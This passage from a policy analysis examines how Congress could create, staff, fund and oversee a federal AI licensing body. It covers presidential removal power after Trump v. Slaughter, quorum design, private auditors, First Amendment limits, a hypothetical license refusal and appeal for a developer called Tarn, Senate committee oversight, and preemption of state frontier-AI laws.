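Evidence of how long safeguards withstand attack and how well Tarn monitors use would lose most of its value once the model's weights were published, because users could train the safeguards away and Tarn couldn't monitor what people did with their own copies. The decision would have to rest mainly on tests of ability, run on a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. These tests rarely show that an ability is absent, so officials would have the least evidence for the decision they most need to get right the first time.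 They would also lack a standard for judging the results. IFP lists the level of ability at which open-weight models pose an unacceptable biological risk among the questions that policymakers still can't answer.

The difference between wrongly refusing and wrongly approving is also greater for open weights. If officials wrongly refuse Tarn permission to publish, the delay hurts researchers and small companies that wanted to run the model themselves, but officials can reverse the decision in six months. They can't reverse a wrong approval. This favors a stricter test and a willingness to wait, but not a permanent refusal, because circumstances may change. The hospital software companies may fix the flaws, or a foreign developer may publish an equally capable model, and refusing Tarn would then prevent very little. The law could make each refusal expire after six months unless officials name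 the danger that still justifies it.

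## How Congress would create the body and keep it accountable

The official who decides on Tarn's license may have to rely on inconclusive tests and a vague standard, so it matters who appoints that official and who can fire them. Since 2023, different proposals have given the decision to an independent commission, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new Cabinet department.

### Four places to put the decision

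| | Who appoints the head | Who can remove the head | Funding | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commission | The president, with Senate approval of each member | The president, probably without giving a reason | $500 million a year in the Graham–Warren bill | Probably a year or more |
| Commerce Department office | The president, with Senate approval, for an under secretary | The president | $100 million a year in the June draft of the FRONTIER Act | Months, since CAISI already exists |
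| Energy Department program | The president, with Senate approval, for the Energy Secretary | The president | No new money in S. 2938 | 90 days, for testing only |
| New Cabinet department | The president, with Senate approval | The president | Whatever Congress appropriates | No fixed date in the Sanders–Casar bill |

New agencies are slow to build. President Obama signed the law creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and the Senate didn't confirm its first director until 2013. The Energy Department opened two months after Congress created it in 1977, but it took in thousands of employees from existing agencies. An AI department could take over CAISI, but CAISI's budget would pay for fewer than 30 people.

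Commerce could start soonest because CAISI already tests models. But CAISI has no statute of its own, so an administration could easily reorganize it. In February, four senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to authorize it (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership*, 2026). The bill would have CAISI both develop standards and speed up American innovation, and those jobs would conflict if CAISI had to refuse licenses. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and licensed nuclear power. The Energy Department also promotes AI, but its weapons laboratories have secure buildings and staff used to keeping secrets, which CAISI would have to borrow or acquire.

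### The president's power to fire regulators

The main attraction of a commission used to be that the president could not easily fire its members. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from removal unless they neglected their duties or misbehaved. Congress gave dozens of other agencies similar protection.

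In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct but said keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 on June 29 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling the 1935 case. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that voters can hold the president responsible only if he can fire subordinates. It added that freeing officials from the president's control often just makes them more subservient to Congress.

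The Court ruled only on the FTC, but its reasoning would almost certainly cover an AI licensing commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority's test, under which an agency has executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". A licensing body would do that whenever it refused an application, and it would also write binding rules and take violators to court, as the FTC does.

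On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection against removal without cause because of the central bank's distinct history. The National Law Review reports that a governor is also entitled to notice and some chance to respond. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why agencies that influence monetary policy should be the only exception. A future Court might widen the exception, but an AI commission has no history comparable to the Federal Reserve's.

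The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Graham held up as a model in 2023, has lost its independence too. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) calls it a "normal" executive agency under direct presidential control. A 2025 executive order also required independent agencies to send major rules to the White House for review, and the president can now fire an agency head who refuses, according to another article in the National Law Review.

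Removal protection is less important to licensing than this history suggests. The FDA's commissioner has never had it, and the FDA still kept thalidomide off the American market. But the agency has also faced political interference. In December 2011, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled its decision to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The FDA's commissioner said publicly that the evidence supported the sale. The scientists' written record exposed the interference, but only sixteen months later, when a federal judge found that politics had motivated the refusal.

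Congress could require the same record for AI. It probably can't give a career scientist the final decision, because the Supreme Court ruled in a 2021 patent case that a presidential appointee must be able to review such officials' decisions. But it could require an appointee who overrules the scientist to do so in writing and send both opinions to Congress.

### Votes, quorums and deadlock

A commission can still make political control harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority for the commission to act. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to grant a license. At least one member of the other party would have to agree. If the president fired both members from that party, the remaining three could not grant any licenses.

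A president who wants quick releases would then have a reason to leave the members in place. The rule wouldn't protect a company the president disliked, though, because two votes would be enough to refuse it a license. Requiring four votes to refuse would protect the company, but then firing two members would make refusals impossible.

Deadlock also does more damage in licensing than in most regulation. If an AI commission lost its quorum, every new model would have to wait for a license, including harmless ones. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal workers, lacked a quorum for more than five years, starting in January 2017, and thousands of cases piled up. The Senate could in effect impose a moratorium on new models, without Congress ever voting for one, by refusing to confirm commissioners.

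### Moving part of the decision outside government

Some people conclude from *Slaughter* that private auditors should have a larger role in regulating AI. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that a president can't fire an auditor "by letter on a Friday evening", and that auditors could give the public an expert check on official claims that a model is dangerous. In June, outsiders had to choose between the government's undisclosed evidence against Fable and Anthropic's self-interested reply. Freedman also calls the ruling an opportunity in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, though he runs Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification.

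Evidence suggests that the accuracy of private auditors depends on who hires them. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo and colleagues. Auditors whom factories chose and paid regularly underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. This result supports having the government assign evaluators, as Trahan's November bill would, although measuring pollution is much easier than measuring whether an AI model will deceive people.

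A stronger proposal would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI developers would have to join and fund a similar body and submit models to it before release. Morgan (2026) objects in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Washington Legal Foundation) that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Supporters of a FINRA-like body reply that a government agency could direct or veto its actions.

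Courts have given some support to each side. In 2025, the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help calculate charges for a federal phone subsidy because a federal agency made the final decisions. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the government reviewed the case, since expulsion would probably have put the firm out of business. A private body's refusal to license Tarn could be just as damaging, so in the safest design a government official would review the refusal before it took effect. That official would answer to the president, so private auditors can slow political interference but can't remove it. Wilf-Townsend accepts this and thinks complete independence would be undesirable anyway, because an industry this important needs public accountability.

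### How much the statute has to settle

Congress can't give away its power to make law, so a statute has to give an agency some principle to follow. Courts have rarely found that principle too vague. In 1943, the Supreme Court upheld a law that licensed radio stations according to the "public interest". In 2025, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* upheld the charges that fund phone subsidies by a 6–3 vote, although Congress had set no maximum. A law telling officials to license AI models that are "safe" would probably survive too, though the three dissenters in 2025 wanted Congress to decide more itself. The 2025 ruling also helps a law that funds a licensing body through fees, as long as Congress specifies what the fees are for.

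The statute's wording matters more once an applicant goes to court. *Loper Bright*, decided in 2024, ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes but left agencies more freedom over facts. Suppose officials refuse Tarn a license because they consider its model a "cyber weapon" that poses an unacceptable risk. A judge would decide independently what "cyber weapon" means. The judge would mostly accept the officials' findings on whether the model broke into the test network, if the evidence supported them. To review the decision that the risk was unacceptable, the judge would ask whether Congress left that choice to the agency and whether officials explained it sensibly.

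Judges are often reluctant to second-guess technical predictions. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said courts should defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions at the frontiers of its field. An AI regulator would rely heavily on that case. Tarn could answer that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew on decades of engineering, while the AI office had a few weeks of tests that its own staff called inconclusive.

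Agencies shouldn't count on judges to infer powers that Congress left out of a law. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act, for example, didn't clearly let CAISI punish a developer for ignoring its auditor's advice. Bullock thought CAISI might try to fill the gap with a rule, but warned that courts have been skeptical of such efforts.

### Whether refusing a license restrains speech

Courts apply the First Amendment most strictly to laws that require permission before publishing, which lawyers call prior restraints. The closest precedent also involved export licenses. In the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed a license to publish an encryption program online. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed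 its rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

A developer who wanted to publish a model's weights would compare them to Bernstein's code, because researchers study weights and share discoveries by publishing them. The government would reply that programmers read source code to learn ideas, while almost everybody who downloads weights wants to run them. Other courts have protected code as speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does when someone runs it.

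Selling access to a model raises a different question, because customers receive the model's answers rather than its weights. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A developer could argue that it makes expressive choices when it trains a model to respond in a certain way, and that customers have a right to receive information. Both arguments have some merit, and an appeals court could easily rule that such output is speech.

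The outcome would greatly affect the design of a license. In 1965, the Supreme Court told Maryland's film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly if they wanted to stop a film, and prove there that it wasn't protected speech. If the same rules applied to AI, officials would have to prove that Tarn's model was dangerous. Licensing would then lose its main advantage, which is that the applicant has to prove safety. That requirement let Frances Kelsey refuse thalidomide because the manufacturer's evidence was poor.

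Whether refusing a license is constitutional would depend largely on the reason. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, because the government's concern about data collection was unrelated to what users said. Refusing a license because an AI agent can break into hospitals looks similar, since the concern is the agent's conduct. A refusal would be harder to defend if the concern were that a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen, because the danger comes from the information. A refusal based on the model's political opinions would almost certainly be unconstitutional. The statute should still forbid it, because a company that needs a license may give in to an informal request before a judge hears about it.

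### One refusal from application to appeal

Suppose Tarn applies on December 31 and a Commerce Department office has 60 days to decide, until March 1, when Tarn plans to launch. The deadline is meant to stop officials from blocking an application by ignoring it, so the law has to say what happens if they miss it. Automatic approval would push nervous officials to refuse on the last day, while automatic refusal would give them no reason to hurry. If the model runs on Tarn's own servers, Tarn could get a limited license to sell to a few vetted customers when the office misses the deadline. If Tarn plans to publish the model's weights, it would be safer to let Tarn ask a judge to order a decision.

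On February 20, the office refuses and explains why in writing. In 6 of 20 trials, the model helped a volunteer with no hacking experience shut down a copy of a hospital network, and Tarn's safeguards failed within three hours. The office also lists what Tarn would have to change. Judges assess an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so officials could not defend the refusal later with a better explanation. Written reasons also help judges recognize when an agency's stated reason is false. In 2019, the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the Commerce Department's stated reason seemed contrived.

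The full reasons would be useful to hackers and competitors, so the office publishes a summary and gives Tarn the complete version. Some of the evidence might be classified. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its American wind farms on security grounds, should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Congress could go further for AI and let a lawyer with a security clearance see the classified evidence on Tarn's behalf. Otherwise, an official with a weak case could prevent Tarn from challenging it by classifying the evidence.

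Tarn takes its case to the federal appeals court in Washington on March 2, and the law gives the judges 60 days to rule. An appeals board inside the agency might be faster and know more about AI, but its independence is in doubt. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) examines whether even specialized bodies like the Tax Court can stay independent after *Slaughter*, a question the Supreme Court left open.

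On May 1, the judges find that the practice network lacked a security update that every real hospital has installed. They send the case back to the office rather than grant the license themselves, because they can't judge whether the model is safe. The office has 30 days to rerun the tests. If Tarn passes, it can launch on May 31, three months late. By then a competitor may have released a newer model, so an appeal protects Tarn from a bad decision much less than a careful first review would.

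The office also reports to Congress every three months on how many licenses it granted and refused, how long each took, and every case in which a political appointee overruled the staff. It sends the confidential details to a few committees. Senators might then see patterns that would be hard to detect from a single refusal, such as the president's critics waiting twice as long as his friends.

The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might also have the power to override restrictions on a model. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. Both chambers would therefore have to pass a measure, which the president who imposed the restriction could veto. A time limit works better because the restriction would end automatically unless Congress extended it.

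General administrative law normally gives a license holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before a suspension, except when public safety requires faster action. If officials learned that Tarn's licensed model was attacking hospitals, they would suspend the license first and give Tarn a hearing within days. They should still have to write down their reasons, even if only in a page, and tell Congress at once.

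Renewals are the main danger. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later. The July FRONTIER Act doesn't limit how many times the Secretary can renew an order. Congress could require a judge to approve any renewal after the second.

### Which senators would watch it

The choice of institution also determines which committee holds the hearings. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department, the Energy Committee oversees most of the Energy Department, and the Intelligence Committee oversees the NSA. The Judiciary Committee held the 2023 hearing with Altman and received the Graham–Warren bill.

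These divisions affect what passes. In September, Commerce chair Cruz blocked a bill from Warner, of the Intelligence Committee, while he was negotiating a different one. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

Several Democrats want a select committee on AI, which would bring these responsibilities together. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted one to coordinate policy. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked both party leaders to support one from the start of the next Congress, according to *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego).

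John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea after the November election, when Democrats won control of the next Senate. In a letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he asked Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to consider a select committee with enough power and resources to keep pace with AI. He wanted it to complement existing committees, and the next majority leader to have a plan for regulation from the first day. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are still debating how best to set up safeguards quickly.

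The Senate could create the committee without the House or the president. The committee's usefulness would depend on its powers, which Hickenlooper's letter does not specify. The Senate's Intelligence Committee, itself a select committee, can write bills and question nominees, while the Special Committee on Aging can only investigate. An AI committee that could not write bills would add another set of hearings and leave the Commerce Committee in control of legislation. Giving it that power would take work from powerful chairs, who would probably resist. The Senate eased this problem in 1976 by reserving seats on the Intelligence Committee for members of four other committees.

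Hickenlooper also told party leaders he hoped that the committee would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". But a committee with that purpose would find it harder to get Republican help if a Democratic president misused the licenses.

The change in majority matters whether or not the Senate creates a new committee. In August, five Senate Democrats asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Officials can ignore a letter from minority senators, but from January Democrats will chair the committees, which can issue subpoenas and delay nominees.

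At a confirmation hearing, senators could ask a nominee to describe a model the nominee would refuse to license, and what evidence would change that decision. They could also make the nominee promise to report calls from the White House about particular applications. But the president can often fill a vacancy with an acting official for 210 days, and longer while a nomination is pending. CAISI's recent directors didn't need Senate approval. A statute could require confirmation and bar an acting head from overruling the staff.

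Each large department has an inspector general who looks for waste and misconduct, and the one at Commerce could check whether similar companies got similar treatment. Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law required, so Congress shouldn't rely on them alone. It could also ask the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose head the president can't fire, to review a sample of decisions every year.

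**Whistleblowers.** These people can investigate a problem only if someone tells them about it. According to Bullock, the June draft of the FRONTIER Act protected AI company employees only if they reported a violation of federal law. A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would also protect those who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no law has been broken. That protection matters more with a new technology, because the most serious danger may be one that Congress hasn't thought to prohibit.

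A licensing law that expires after, say, five years would force Congress to look at the evidence again, but it would also let a few opponents end the law by delaying its renewal. In July 2023, a program to protect high-risk chemical plants from terrorists expired after one senator objected to a quick renewal, and inspectors lost their authority to enter the plants. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the old law continue for a year if the House and Senate are still negotiating.

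### What the states already require

While Congress debated, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI, none of which requires a license. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says that the laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and that mandatory transparency is the right place to start.

| | Main requirements | What officials can add |
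|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report serious incidents | Very little |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Nearly the same | Some rules, written by the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois (AISMA) | Nearly the same, plus a yearly independent audit | No explicit power to write rules |

A developer can obey these laws without revealing much. Bullock points out that xAI met California's requirements with a brief framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and that state officials had no realistic way to demand more. Illinois goes furthest by requiring audits, but developers pay their own auditors, and Bullock doubts that the state has the capacity to keep them strict.

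California came closer to licensing in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). States may also try to restrict development without passing new laws. Lau and colleagues report that Florida sought in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

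### Whether a federal law should replace them

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides a conflicting state law, or when Congress bars states from regulating a subject at all. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have put a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

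Bullock doubted that a court would read the clause as blocking only the three frontier laws, as some people did. In an earlier case, federal law stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses, so California banned the sale of certain pork instead. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses. By the same logic, a state could not escape the draft by banning the sale of models that developers had trained in a particular way. Bullock expected the clause to override a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many laws on children's chatbots. The greater loss might have been future state laws, since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws.

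The July bill narrowed the clause to three specific functions and left states free to regulate deployment, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised its uniform standards as better than a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Congressman Obernolte's office.

In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organizations asked instead for federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. They warned against eliminating "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". As of December, none of the three main bills displaced stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

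The coalition has the better argument on transparency rules, because a company can publish one report that satisfies the strictest state, and the extra cost is small for a business that spends billions on training. The case for a single national rule is stronger for licenses. If every state could refuse a license, Tarn would need 51 approvals, and one large state could keep a model off much of the market. Congress could bar states from requiring their own license for a federally licensed model, and still let them demand reports, regulate how hospitals use AI, and hear lawsuits.

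If Congress wanted a federal license to override state law, it would have to say so clearly, especially about lawsuits. In 2008, the Supreme Court blocked a patient's state lawsuit over an FDA-approved medical device because the device statute had a clause overriding state requirements. A year later, it allowed a lawsuit over an FDA-approved drug label because the drug statute had no such clause. If a hospital sued Tarn after an attack, the federal license might end the case or might only be evidence that Tarn had been careful.

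If Congress doesn't say whether the licensing law displaces state laws, the executive branch could also claim that it does. Lawfare reports that the FTC recently claimed that existing federal law displaces some state AI laws by implication, and calls this an early sign of how *Slaughter* may change the agency. After *Loper Bright*, a judge needn't accept the FTC's reading, but states might hesitate to enforce their laws while the case was in court.

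If a licensing law took effect 18 months after the president signed it, as most of the SAFE draft would, but overrode state laws immediately, developers would be subject to neither the state laws nor the licensing law in the meantime. Congress could prevent this by keeping the state laws in force until the licensing body issues its first decision.
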